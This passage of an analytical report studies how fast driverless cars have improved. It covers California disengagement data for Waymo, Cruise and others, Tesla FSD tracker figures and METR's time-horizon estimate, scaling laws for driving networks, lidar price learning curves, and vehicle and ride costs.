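|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −0.021 (0.016) | −22% | −47% to +13% |
| Cruise | 154 | −0.072 (0.012) | −58% | −68% to −44% |
| Pony AI | 43 | −0.146 (0.042) | −83% | −94% to −53% |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.008 (0.023) | +10% | −36% to +89% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, but Waymo's trend is not distinguishable from zero. Waymo's improvement would have looked borderline significant if the analysis had not allowed for extra variation. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

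This result is consistent with the much larger improvement in the annual table. Waymo's average rose only from 11,017 to 13,219 miles per disengagement between the two years studied, and a gain that small is hard to detect with 224 events. Two years of data can reveal little, even for the company with the most test miles. Someone could have used these data in early 2020 to argue that Waymo had stalled, or the 2020 report a year later to argue that it was improving quickly, but would have had too few events to be sure in either case.

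### Do fewer disengagements mean better driving?

Cruise is the strongest counterexample to treating miles per disengagement as a measure of readiness. Its figure roughly doubled each year on average, from 12,221 in 2019 to 28,520 in 2020, about 41,700 in 2021 and nearly 96,000 in 2022, when it led the field with nine disengagements in 863,000 miles. Cruise reported no disengagements for the year to November 2023, but in October 2023 the DMV suspended its permits for both testing and deployment (Carrier Management, 2024).

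Cruise's cars received a lot of human help that these figures did not include. Michigan Public (2023) cites a New York Times report that remote workers had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Remote advice to a car that stays in autonomous mode does not count as a disengagement, so a company can have a very low disengagement rate and still depend heavily on people.

Companies also decide what counts as a disengagement. A safety driver may take over in a situation that looks dangerous, and a later simulation may show that the car would have coped. The Robot Report notes that some companies would report such a case and others would not. Templeton guessed that companies with more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were trying to count only real safety problems, and that many of the others were not. In 2020, Waymo reported 29,945 miles per disengagement and Toyota 2.4, but Toyota's cars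 were probably not 12,000 times worse. Mercedes-Benz reported 1,167 disengagements in 2020, one every 26 miles, and none in 2023.

Some of the best results are based on very few disengagements. AutoX, a Chinese company, ranked first in 2021 with one disengagement in about 50,000 miles, and a second would have halved its score. Zoox averaged 177,602 miles per disengagement in 2023, when it had four. In 2025 it had 20 and averaged 60,682 miles, still three times Waymo's average, although by then Waymo was running a large commercial service and Zoox a small free one.

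These problems mostly affect comparisons between companies, which the DMV has repeatedly said the reports are not for. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, treat such comparisons as an example of a wider mistake, which is reading a regulator's monitoring data as if it came from a designed test. An event count can be accurate and still not measure ability, because it also depends on how much and where the system drove, and on who decided what to record.

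Following one company over time avoids some of these problems if its reporting habits stay the same, but its cars, software and routes still change. Crowe quotes Waymo's objection that its testing spans different vehicles, software, environments and goals, so the yearly rate "can't be predictive of real world performance". Waymo had cited falling disengagement rates as evidence of progress in its posts on the 2016 and 2018 reports. However, it had the best figure in the state the year it objected, so it was not just excusing a poor result.

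The safety drivers change too, and they initiated 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements in 2023. The software initiated the other 21. If only those 21 were counted, the average distance between disengagements would have been about 175,000 miles instead of 17,311. Most of the count therefore depends on when a driver felt uneasy enough to take over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that this judgement is likely to shift as the car improves. A driver who has seen the system cope for months may trust it more, watch it less closely and so miss real errors. The disengagement rate would then fall faster than the error rate. Publishing the disengagement rate also gives companies a reason to lower it without making the cars safer, for example by discouraging cautious drivers from taking over.

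### The driving that the reports miss

Since about 2022, Waymo's series has left out the company's most reliable driving, which is the most serious problem with the data from that period. California exempts cars that run under a deployment permit from disengagement reporting, and Waymo moved its driverless passenger service onto such a permit as the service grew. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, recorded fewer than 10,000 driverless passenger miles per quarter across all companies before December 2022. By 2024, the quarterly total was above two million.

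The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that all companies together drove 4.5 million test miles in the year to November 2024, half as many as the year before. Driverless test miles fell from 3.3 million to 0.55 million. Waymo alone drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024, about three times the test miles driven in the whole state.

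The driving that remains in the reports probably includes more new software, new vehicles and unfamiliar streets, because a company with a working service still needs safety drivers to test those. If so, the slow growth in Waymo's figure after 2023 may reflect harder tests more than slower learning. The figure also depends on which test miles are counted. The Robot Report's 17,311 miles per disengagement for 2023 leaves out 1.2 million driverless test miles, which would raise the figure to about 22,900.

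Crash records offer a check on how far the two kinds of driving have diverged. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a crash serious enough for a police report about once every 246,000 miles. If a forecaster in 2025 had treated every disengagement as a crash that the safety driver prevented, they would have concluded that Waymo's 19,234 miles per disengagement had to double 3.7 more times to match human drivers. That would take 4 years at the 2015 to 2020 pace, 9 years at the 2015 to 2025 pace, and 17 years at the 2016 to 2025 pace. But Waymo's driverless cars had already been on the road for five years, and up to the end of 2024 they had a comparable crash only about once every 780,000 miles.

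Most disengagements cannot have prevented a crash, and the disengagement rate in a given year is a poor guide to when a car can operate without a human driver. The trend in the rate is more useful, but mainly before 2021, when Waymo's testing in California was still fairly consistent and its deployed service was outside the state. For those years, the reports are decent evidence that the software's failure rate fell quickly with experience. They contain no comparable evidence about how fast the deployed cars have improved since.

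### What replaces the reports

A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have closed the gap earlier by requiring companies, from July 2025, to report disengagements by deployed cars as well as test cars. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

The rules that the state adopted in April 2026 drop the disengagement report and ask for more specific events. In the version that the California DMV described in February, they were:

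| What companies report | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Failures that affect the system's ability to drive | Testing with a safety driver, and deployment |
| Vehicles that become immobilised | Driverless testing, and deployment |
| Hard braking | Testing with or without a safety driver |
| Miles driven | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | In line with the federal reporting order of June 2025 |
| Notices from police about traffic violations | Violations by autonomous vehicles |

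The definition of hard braking leaves little to judgement. An event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. A computer can find every such event in the car's logs. The California DMV (2026) instructs companies to submit standard data files monthly and quarterly, so outsiders should no longer have to wait a year for new figures.

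Some of the old difficulties will remain. Hard braking is sometimes the right response, such as when a child runs into the road. Companies will still have to decide which software faults count as failures that affect driving. Streets will also differ in difficulty, so a company's rate of hard braking will change when it enters a new city.

The biggest gain for measuring learning is that the data on failures, immobilised cars and miles will all cover deployed vehicles. Dividing failures and immobilisations by miles would give failure rates for the cars that carry passengers, which California's public data have never allowed. But none of the new measures corresponds to a disengagement, so they cannot extend Waymo's series beyond 2025. A new learning curve will have to start from 2026, and by then Waymo's cars had already driven well over 100 million driverless miles.

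## Did larger neural networks make driving improve faster?

Driverless-car companies have been replacing software made of many small programs, each built for one job, with a few large neural networks that learn from recorded driving. In Waymo's simulations, larger networks make fewer mistakes. The evidence from real roads is weaker. Between 2025 and 2026, the distance Tesla's cars drove between dangerous errors increased about fivefold, but drivers took over for other reasons about as often as before. Waymo's public figures cannot show whether its cars improved faster after the change.

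### From many modules to a few networks

In the older design, separate modules detected pedestrians, tracked cars and recognised when a light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Tesla replaced its hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. It made the change for city streets early in 2024 and for highways that September, according to *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025).

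Waymo's system is only partly end-to-end. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one network that combines camera, lidar and radar data (lidar measures distance with laser light) and another that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path. The parts are trained together, but they also produce an explicit list of objects and lanes, which a separate program uses to check each path. The full models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

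Larger neural networks could raise both the growth rate of experience, g, and the learning exponent, b, which together set the pace of a learning curve. When engineers handle rare situations one at a time, the size of the team limits progress. A network can improve in many situations during one training run, including some that nobody had listed. Its experience consists of data and computing power, which a company can increase much faster than its staff, so g would rise. The exponent b would rise only if lessons from one situation carry over to others, which they mostly won't if the long tail consists of thousands of unrelated problems.

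### Scaling laws for driving

A scaling law is a learning curve that measures experience by the computing power, data or model size used in training. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) looked for one in 447,000 hours of Waymo driving, covering 5.6 million miles with a person at the wheel. The team trained 84 networks of between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. Each network received five seconds of positions, road layout and traffic-light states, and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

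The networks work much like language models. They divide each movement into small steps from a fixed vocabulary and predict one step after another. Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a talk on Waymo's methods, compares the resulting paths to sentences in a new language. Training lowers the loss, which is high when a network gives a low probability to what the road users really did. With C for training compute, the loss of the best network at each budget followed

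L(C) = a C^(−b) + L∞

This is Wright's law with an added constant, L∞, which is a floor that more compute cannot remove. The formula fits the data much better with this constant. Some of the floor may come from real unpredictability, since nobody can know for certain whether the car ahead will turn. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that much of it comes from the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified description of each scene. If they are right, better data would lower the floor.

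With ten times as much compute, the best results came from making the network about 4.3 times larger and training it on about 2.8 times as many examples. At a given compute budget, the best driving network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, so it needed far more data for its size. One suggested reason is that most recorded driving is uneventful, and a network has to see a lot of it to learn the less common situations. If so, this long tail creates a need for more data, which Waymo has. In 2025 its driverless cars covered 5.6 million miles about every two and a half weeks.

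Earlier studies had often found that improvements in predicting traffic did not carry over to driving. The Waymo researchers therefore gave each network a route and let it drive in 30-second simulations, where some of the other road users could react to it. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if its progress along the route was much greater or much less than the human driver's. Failures fell steadily as training compute grew, again approaching a lower limit.

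The researchers caution that compute varied by only a factor of a few hundred, too little to establish that simulated failures follow a power law. Waymo (2025) announced the study with bolder claims about what the result meant for real roads, which the study did not test. The simulations, at half a minute each, are also too short to measure much about the rarest failures. At the dataset's average speed of about 12.5 miles per hour, a driverless Waymo would drive for about 7.5 million half-minutes per crash serious enough for a police report. A network can therefore get much better at difficult but familiar scenes without anyone knowing whether it has improved at events that rare.

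Other groups' results are mixed. Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo cite Zheng and colleagues, who found a power law with 30,000 hours of data and large gains from adding more rare situations to the data. They also cite Yao and colleagues, whose largest networks began to memorise their training data and who warned against scaling past a certain point. Yao's group used much less compute than the Waymo group, which does not report the same problem.

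### General-purpose models at the wheel

A model trained on a large part of the internet has training data about burning cars and police hand signals, even if no test car has encountered them. If that knowledge transferred to driving, it could help cars handle more rare situations without any extra miles. Waymo uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text and was trained with Google's Gemini. When a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane looks clear, the model can prompt the car to turn round or take another route.

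Waymo doesn't let this model drive by itself because, the company reports, vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness. Faster networks do the driving, and the language model supplies hints. Waymo gives no figures for how often the hints help. The hints did not prevent the incidents that led to California's freeway ban in November 2026.

Large models may help more by generating training data. Waymo (2026) announced a simulator that produces realistic camera and lidar data for events such as a vehicle driving the wrong way down the road. Driving software can then be trained on an event thousands of times before a car encounters it. But engineers must first think of the event or a model must generate it, and Waymo maintains that driverless miles reveal situations that simulation and supervised driving do not.

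### METR's estimate for Tesla

A driver must supervise Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system at all times. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025 by the research organisation METR, estimated how fast FSD was improving. METR usually measures an AI system's abilities by its time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. For driving, METR counted an hour on the road without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

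METR took its data on Tesla disengagements from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners report their drives. METR weighted city and highway miles equally and converted them to time at 30 and 60 miles per hour, respectively. It then multiplied the average time between failures by ln 2 (about 0.69) to get the drive length with a 50% chance of no failure. This assumes that failures come at a constant rate, so the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), where k is the average number of minutes between failures. That chance is 50% when t = k ln 2.

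For example, Hetzner reported in January 2025 that version 13.2 went 724 highway miles or 40 city miles between critical disengagements. Driving one mile of each takes three minutes and produces an average of 0.026 failures, nearly all from the city mile. The average time between failures is therefore 114 minutes, and the time horizon is 79 minutes.

METR found that the time horizon for driving doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. This was much slower than in software and mathematics, where it doubled every two to six months. The assumed speeds and the factor of ln 2 affect the level of the time horizon but not its growth rate, which depends only on the trend in the reports and the weight given to city driving.

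The reports have obvious weaknesses because they come from volunteers, who choose when to use the system and may avoid roads where they expect it to fail. Those who contribute most receive weekly recognition (Fortune, 2025). Chance is less of a problem for the bigger versions. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, counted 40,000 miles on version 13.2.9. Fortune gives a rate of one critical disengagement per 340 miles, which implies about 120 disengagements, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%.

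A bias that stays the same from year to year would not change the estimated doubling time, but owners' habits probably do change, which would skew the estimate. Owners who come to trust the system may try it on harder streets, which would hide some of its improvement. They may also take over less readily, like safety drivers, which would exaggerate the improvement.

METR considered the absence of Waymo a bigger problem, because Waymo is probably far ahead but does not publish the data the method needs. The closest available data are in Waymo's California disengagement reports. At 30 miles per hour, Waymo's 2025 figure of 19,234 miles per disengagement would give a time horizon of about 440 hours.

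### Did Tesla's curve become steeper?

*The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a mid-2026 analysis on a personal blog, uses later data from the same website. On the FSD Community Tracker, a disengagement counts as critical if the driver takes over for safety, such as to avoid an accident or stop the car from running a red light. Taking over because the car is in the wrong lane is usually non-critical.

| Version | Released | Miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with no disengagement of any kind |
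|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3 | early 2024 | 177 | 121 | 57% |
| 12.5 | mid-2024 | 273 | 129 | 74% |
| 13.2 | late 2024 | 444 | 217 | 80% |
| 14.1 | October 2025 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 84% |
| 14.2 | late 2025 | 1,642 | 696 | 83% |
| 14.3 | spring 2026 | 1,750 | 853 | 65% |

Version 14.1 went to a small group of early users, and its score comes from too few drives to be reliable. The city figure of 217 miles for version 13.2 is more than five times the 40 miles Hetzner reported when that version was new, so early results for any version deserve little trust.

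The move to an end-to-end network in the city brought no immediate gain. Version 11.4.4, the last major release of the old design in the blog's series, went 208 miles between critical disengagements in 2023, compared with 177 for version 12.3. Moving to an end-to-end network on the highway may have helped more. Musk praised a rise from 85 to 724 highway miles between versions 12.5 and 13.2 as "exponential improvement", but Hetzner points out that the lower figure included builds from before the switch and that progress after the switch was much more gradual. Part of the jump therefore seems to have come with the switch.

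The largest change came after version 13.2.9. Tesla's miles per critical disengagement rose from 128 in mid-2022 to 395 on that version in May 2025, doubling about every 22 months, which agrees well with METR's estimate. At that pace, the figure would have reached about 600 by June 2026. For version 14 as a whole it was 1,950, a doubling time of under six months since version 13.2.9. The blog's fit gives a doubling time of 0.97 years for the whole period, but it dates version 13.2.9 to mid-2024, almost a year too early.

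A single jump between versions is weak evidence of a steeper curve, especially since version 14.3 scored only 7% higher than 14.2. Electrek noted that version 14 was the first significant update for customers in a year and probably included work from Tesla's taxi fleet. The reports don't show how much of the jump came from a better network, better data, or a year of accumulated fixes.

The last column of the table shows less progress. The share of drives with no disengagement barely rose between versions 13.2 and 14.2, then fell sharply in version 14.3, which the blog attributes to one faulty build. METR's post does not specify whether it used critical disengagements or all of them. This matters because, measured by safety errors, Tesla improved several times faster after METR's estimate than before it, but the share of drives the car finished without any help hardly improved.

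The arrival of less experienced drivers does not explain these results, since leaving out people who had driven under 50 miles changed the shares by at most half a percentage point. Among the seventeen people who recorded critical disengagements on both version 13 and version 14, the share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by an average of 1.6 percentage points. This figure probably understates the gain, because it excludes everyone whose critical disengagements disappeared on version 14.

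Crash reports from later in 2026 look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, found that crashes with Tesla's driver assistance rose faster than the miles driven. From January to September, crashes that set off an airbag were 2.7 times as common as a year earlier. But city driving grew from 36% to 42% of the system's miles over roughly the same period, which would raise the crash rate even if the software stayed the same. The crash rate in supervised driving also depends on how attentive drivers are.

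### Why is Tesla behind Waymo?

In 2025, Waymo's test cars drove about 49 times as far between disengagements as Teslas running Full Self-Driving version 13.2.9 drove between critical disengagements. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because Waymo uses trained safety drivers and decides for itself which events count as disengagements.

Waymo's cars combine cameras with lidar and radar, while Tesla's system relies on cameras. Waymo considers its 200 million miles proof that cameras alone are not enough. Those miles show that the combination works, but they are weak evidence about how well the same software would do without lidar, since Waymo's post doesn't compare the two. Lidar and radar have a clear advantage in rain, fog and darkness, though they make each car more expensive.

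Onboard computing explains part of the gap. Teslas with an older computer ran version 12.6.4 while newer cars ran 13.2.9, and TeslaFi's *Software Tracker* shows that the same updates included both versions. The older cars went 209 miles between critical disengagements and the newer ones went 395. The newer cars also have better cameras, so the computer accounts for at most about a twofold difference.

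Version 14 then improved the figure several-fold on cars with that same newer computer. S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* confirms that version 14.3 went to those cars. Their cameras had not changed either, so hardware cannot have been the only thing limiting version 13. Hardware may still set a limit that Tesla has not yet reached.

Waymo also uses detailed maps of a few cities, which let its computers focus on what is new or moving, whereas Tesla's customers use their system on almost any road. The choice of roads matters. In the blog's data, Teslas went 2,524 miles between critical disengagements in Texas and 345 in California, although a few drivers may dominate each state's figure. But Waymo's average also comes from California, much of it from San Francisco, so its detailed maps may explain its lead there, but easier streets do not.

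Tesla's taxis are a closer match because they keep to a limited area. Tesla began running them without a person on board in January 2026, and by September Motorhead counted nearly two million miles driven this way and 24 reported crashes. A remote employee was steering in three of those crashes. The more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describe no cases of remote steering. Tesla's cars thus appear to need more direct help even on chosen streets, which suggests that the size of the operating area is not the whole explanation.

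For forecasting general AI, how quickly Tesla and Waymo have each improved matters more than Tesla being behind. METR's doubling time of 20 months for Tesla is between Waymo's doubling times of about one year for 2015 to 2020 and two and a half years for 2015 to 2025. Using Waymo instead of Tesla would lengthen the time horizon for driving from about an hour to several weeks, but driving would still have improved much more slowly than AI performance on METR's software and mathematics tasks.

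## How fast have the costs of driverless cars fallen?

Between 2015 and 2025, while Waymo's disengagements became rarer, the price of a lidar sensor fell from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred. The cost of the complete vehicle fell much more slowly. The cost of a ride, which also includes remote staff, depots, charging and repairs, is the hardest of the three for outsiders to estimate.

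### Lidar prices

A lidar system for a passenger car cost $75,000 in 2015, according to FleetOwner's *Lidar costs for autonomous trucks are dropping fast*. By 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was selling a long-range model, the ATX, for about $200, or about 1/375 of the 2015 price.

Early sensors, such as those of the American company Velodyne, spun to scan the full circle around the car, while the ATX covers 120 degrees. Three ATX sensors would cover the circle for $600, so the price of equal coverage has fallen about 125-fold. The price of a single unchanged product fell far less. Velodyne's 16-laser sensor sold for about $8,000 in 2016, and the company later halved the price, crediting a new factory (*Velodyne just cut the price of its most popular lidar sensor*, The Drive).

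Hesai's accounts give both prices and unit counts, starting with its *Amendment No. 1 to Form F-1 Registration Statement* (2023). Shipments for later years come from Telematics Wire's *Hesai group releases 2023 financial results* (2024) and from Hesai's *2025 Annual Report* and *Unaudited Financial Results for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Figures for the latest quarter come from *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*, by the business journalist 刘 (2026).

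| Period | Lidars shipped | Cumulative since 2017 | Revenue per lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14,000 | 23,000 | $7,200 |
| 2022 | 80,400 | 103,000 | $2,200 |
| 2023 | 222,000 | 325,000 | $1,200 |
| 2024 | 502,000 | 827,000 | $530 |
| 2025 | 1,620,000 | 2,447,000 | $260 |
| January to September 2026 | 1,830,000 | 4,277,000 | $200 (third quarter) |

The first three prices are slightly too high because they were calculated by dividing Hesai's total revenue, which includes some gas sensors and engineering services, by the number of lidars. A straight-line fit to the logarithms for 2021 to 2025 gives a learning exponent of 0.70, or a learning rate of 39%. That rate is near the top of the usual range for manufactured goods.

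Shrinking profit margins explain very little of the fall in Hesai's lidar prices. Its gross margin fell from 53% in 2021 to 42% in 2025, but its cost of sales per lidar also dropped, from about $3,400 to $155, or 37% per doubling.

A more serious complication is that Hesai's product mix changed. In 2021 its main customers were driverless-car developers, who wanted high performance and cared less about price. By 2022 more than three quarters of its lidars went into ordinary cars with driver assistance. Hesai attributes the fall in its average price from 2024 to 2025 mainly to a growing share of these cheaper units, but by its own figures their share of shipments fell from 91% to 85%. Prices must therefore have fallen within the two groups, driver assistance and robotics.

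Some of that decline came from selling simpler sensors, such as short-range units for robotic lawnmowers. But the cheaper sensor for driver assistance was not obviously worse. Hesai planned to sell its ATX lidar for half the price of the older AT128, according to The Star's *China's Hesai to halve lidar prices next year*. The ATX detects a dark object at 230 metres, compared with a little over 200 for the AT128.

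Hesai's executives have described the starting point very differently. KrASIA's *China LiDAR maker Hesai looks to prove Musk wrong* puts a typical lidar at over $10,000 and gives the chief executive's target as a 99.5% cost cut. Tsai's *How Hesai's cost cuts and key partnerships fuel 4x LiDAR growth* quotes the finance chief describing a fall from over $1,000 to around $200 in five years. A fivefold fall between the end of 2020 and the end of 2024 would mean a learning rate of only about 22%. The finance chief may have meant only car sensors, in which case 22% could be closer than 39% to the true rate for a product of constant quality.

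Other companies' figures confirm that lidar prices fell a long way, but not exactly how fast. FleetOwner quotes executives at the carmaker Geely, which buys lidars, as saying that the price of a long-range unit in China fell from about $4,100 to between $150 and $200. The American manufacturer Luminar was still charging an estimated $1,000. In 2021 the market-research firm LightCounting reported a target price of $500 to $600 for car lidars, so the industry already expected cheap sensors while Hesai was earning thousands of dollars per unit.

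Much of the saving came from redesign. Hesai replaced hundreds of separate parts with a few chips of its own. Its OT128, a lidar for driverless taxis, has the same range, resolution and measurements per second as the Pandar128 of four years earlier. Hesai says the newer model has 66% fewer components and its main production stages take nearly 95% less time. KrASIA reports that the company could not get below about $500 a unit until it began making its own lasers and receivers.

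The volume that made such chips worthwhile came mostly from ordinary cars. At four lidars per car, Waymo's fleet of about 2,500 vehicles in early 2026 would need 10,000, which Hesai shipped every two or three days in 2025. Waymo designs its own lidars, but in *Beginning fully autonomous operations with the 6th-generation Waymo Driver*, it attributes their lower cost to industry-wide price cuts as well as its own chips. Developers of driverless cars thus benefited from a learning curve driven mostly by lidar sales for ordinary cars.

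### The equipped vehicle

Waymo's sixth-generation system goes into the Ojai, a van that the Chinese brand Zeekr builds and Waymo equips in Arizona. It replaces the fifth-generation system on the Jaguar I-PACE, Waymo's main taxi since 2020. Waymo has published the new sensor counts and says the system costs significantly less, but it hasn't given a price. The dollar figures come from The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* and New Mobility News' *Waymo scales up its driverless cars with cheaper hardware*.

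| | Jaguar (fifth generation) | Ojai (sixth generation) | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 | Waymo for the Ojai, press for the Jaguar |
| Lidars and radars | not given | 4 and 6 | Waymo |
| Driving hardware | more than twice as much | under $20,000 | Press; New Mobility News attributes it to Waymo |
| Vehicle before conversion | $75,000 | $38,000 | Press |
| Complete vehicle | about $200,000 | about $125,000 | Morgan Stanley estimate |

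The reported costs of the Ojai add up to at least $47,000 less than Morgan Stanley's estimate for the whole vehicle. The van and driving hardware come to $58,000, and The Next Web reports a 100% import tariff on a declared value of $10,000 to $20,000, which brings the total to $78,000 at most. Installation, calibration and testing could account for some of the gap, or the reported price of the driving hardware could leave out expensive items such as the onboard computer.

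If the estimates are roughly right, the vehicle became 38% cheaper in about six years, or 8% a year. Half of the $75,000 saving came from starting with a cheaper base vehicle, which has little to do with learning to build driverless cars. Cheaper sensors and other driving hardware probably contributed between a quarter and a third, and the Ojai would still be expensive if its lidars were free.

Higher production volume may reduce costs next. Waymo says it is expanding its Arizona factory towards a capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year, and New Mobility News reports a possible order for up to 50,000 Hyundai Ioniq 5s by 2028. Going from 2,500 vehicles to 52,500 would be 4.4 doublings. If everything except the base vehicle had a 20% learning rate, its cost would fall from $87,000 to about $33,000, and the whole vehicle would cost about $71,000. The base vehicle would hardly get cheaper,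 since carmakers have already built many millions of cars.

### The ride

An expensive car can cost little per mile if it drives enough miles. If Waymo's fleet averaged 1,700 cars in 2025, each car drove an average of about 70,000 driverless miles that year. If cars lasted five years at that rate, a $200,000 Jaguar would cost 57 cents per mile and a $125,000 Ojai would cost 36 cents. A car that lasted only two years would cost two and a half times as much per mile.

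The Next Web puts Waymo's annual revenue at an estimated $350 million. That is about $23 a ride for the 15 million rides New Mobility News reports for 2025, or about $17 a ride at the early 2026 rate of 400,000 rides a week. The same revenue comes to $2.90 per driverless mile at 2025 mileage, or $1.75 at the early 2026 pace, counting miles without a passenger.

On these figures, the cost of even the Jaguar would be only a fifth to a third of the revenue. A $200,000 car therefore does not by itself make the service unprofitable unless it wears out quickly or often stands idle, although The Next Web writes that the vehicles "have always been too expensive to scale profitably". Whether Waymo makes money on a ride depends more on its other costs.

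Remote help is one of these costs, and it falls as the software improves. Its cost per mile is the wage per minute times the minutes per request, divided by the miles between requests. Suppose a remote worker costs $30 an hour and each request takes one minute. At Cruise's reported rate of one intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles, remote help would cost 10 to 20 cents per mile. Making requests ten times rarer would save 9 to 18 cents per mile, and another tenfold improvement would save less than 2 cents.

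This calculation assumes that the staff are always busy. A company that keeps enough people on duty for an event like the San Francisco power cut pays most of them to wait on an ordinary day. If the staff were busy a quarter of the time, remote help at Cruise's rate would cost 40 to 80 cents per mile, more per mile than the Ojai itself. Rare situations can therefore be expensive when they affect many cars at once.

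Software failures can stop a fleet from earning anything. The Next Web reports that Waymo suspended service in five American cities in 2026 after a software update failed to keep its cars out of standing water. The company still had to pay for the cars and depots during the suspension.

Cleaning, charging and repairs increase with rides and miles, and better driving software does little to speed up this physical work. Every city also needs a depot and a local team, whatever the size of its fleet. If these cost $10 million a year, they would add $1.43 per mile in a city with 100 cars and 14 cents in a city with 1,000. This saving comes from having more cars in the same city, so most of it does not carry over to the next one.

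Waymo had opened in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*). Because so many of these services are new, its average cost per mile could stay high even as costs fall in each established city. Some engineering carries over. Waymo expected its sixth-generation system to need about half the usual time before it could drive without a person at the wheel, because the software had already learned from earlier fleets. But Waymo also adapts the hardware to local conditions, for example by changing how the sensors are cleaned in cold places.

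Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026, about 46 times its estimated yearly revenue. Much of that money may go into expansion, so the size of the raise doesn't prove that Waymo loses heavily on each ride. For example, buying 50,000 Ojai vehicles at the price Morgan Stanley gives would cost more than $6 billion.

### Why hardware improved faster than reliability

Over the decade to 2025, the price of a lidar fell by a factor of 375, while the distance Waymo's cars drove between disengagements grew about fifteenfold. The learning rates do not support the obvious explanation for this difference, that driving is harder to learn than manufacturing.

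| Measure | Period | Total improvement | Yearly fall in cost or failure rate | Doublings of experience per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesai's revenue per lidar | 2021 to 2025 | 28-fold | 56% | 1.7 | 39% |
| Waymo's disengagements per mile | 2015 to 2025 | 15-fold | 24% | 0.6 | 35% |
| Estimated cost of a Waymo vehicle | 2020 to 2026 | 1.6-fold | 8% | – | – |

Each doubling of experience reduced the disengagement rate by nearly the same percentage as it reduced lidar prices, but experience doubled much more often for lidar. Hesai's cumulative output grew more than a hundredfold in four years, while Waymo's test mileage in California grew nearly fiftyfold in ten. If Waymo's test miles had doubled as often as Hesai's output, and each doubling had still cut its disengagement rate by 35%, that rate would have halved every year.

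The comparison is rough because Waymo's learning rate could be anywhere from 16% to 50%, even before allowing for the problems with disengagement data, and changes in Hesai's products probably inflate lidar's rate. Still, the data show no clear sign that the long tail made Waymo learn unusually little from each doubling of its test miles. They fit better with the view that hardware improved faster because its makers could gain experience faster.

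Part of that advantage comes from how widely the experience is shared. Each lidar made for a family car in China makes the next one cheaper for everyone who buys from the same factory, including driverless-taxi companies. Waymo, by contrast, had to collect most of its driving experience with its own cars, and at first had to pay a safety driver for every extra test mile.

Expensive sensors are also unlikely to be the reason driverless taxis arrived late. When Waymo opened its service in Phoenix in 2020, Hesai's revenue was still about $14,000 per lidar shipped. Prices fell most steeply after that, so the steepest drop could have helped Waymo expand its service but not start it.

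## Why would a domain with many rare failures improve slowly?

The comparison with lidar suggests that a long tail of rare situations need not make learning unusually slow. The size of the slowdown depends on how quickly frequency falls from the most common failures to the rarest, and a simple model gives the exact relationship.

### Fixing each failure the first time

The ways a car can fail can be ranked from most common to rarest. A misjudged gap in traffic might rank near the top, and a pedestrian carrying a disco ball might rank much further down. Tech Brew (2026) takes the disco ball example from Ed Olson, chief executive of the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility. The model assumes that the failure type ranked k happens c k^(−a) times per mile, where c is the rate of the most common type and a is greater than 1. It also assumes that engineers permanently fix each type the first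 time it happens, and that no fix affects any other type.

After n miles, a type with rate r has a chance of e^(−rn) of not having happened yet. The remaining failure rate F(n) adds up every type's rate multiplied by that chance:

F(n) = Σ c k^(−a) e^(−n c k^(−a))

Most types that happen more often than once in n miles have already appeared, and most rarer ones have not. The boundary lies where c k^(−a) = 1/n, which gives k = (cn)^(1/a). Adding up the rates of all the types beyond it gives roughly

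F(n) ≈ c/(a − 1) × (cn)^(−(1 − 1/a))

The failure rate therefore falls as n^(−(1 − 1/a)), which is Wright's law with b = 1 − 1/a.

Suppose a = 2 and the most common type of failure happens once every 1,000 miles. The untested car fails about every 600 miles. After a million miles, engineers have fixed about 55 types and the car fails every 36,000 miles. Reaching one failure every 360,000 miles takes another 99 million miles and about 500 more fixes.

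| a | Share of initial failures from types beyond the first 1,000 | b | Learning rate | Growth in miles per nine | Growth in fixes per nine | Years per nine if total miles double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.50 | 29% | 100 times | 10 times | 6.6 |
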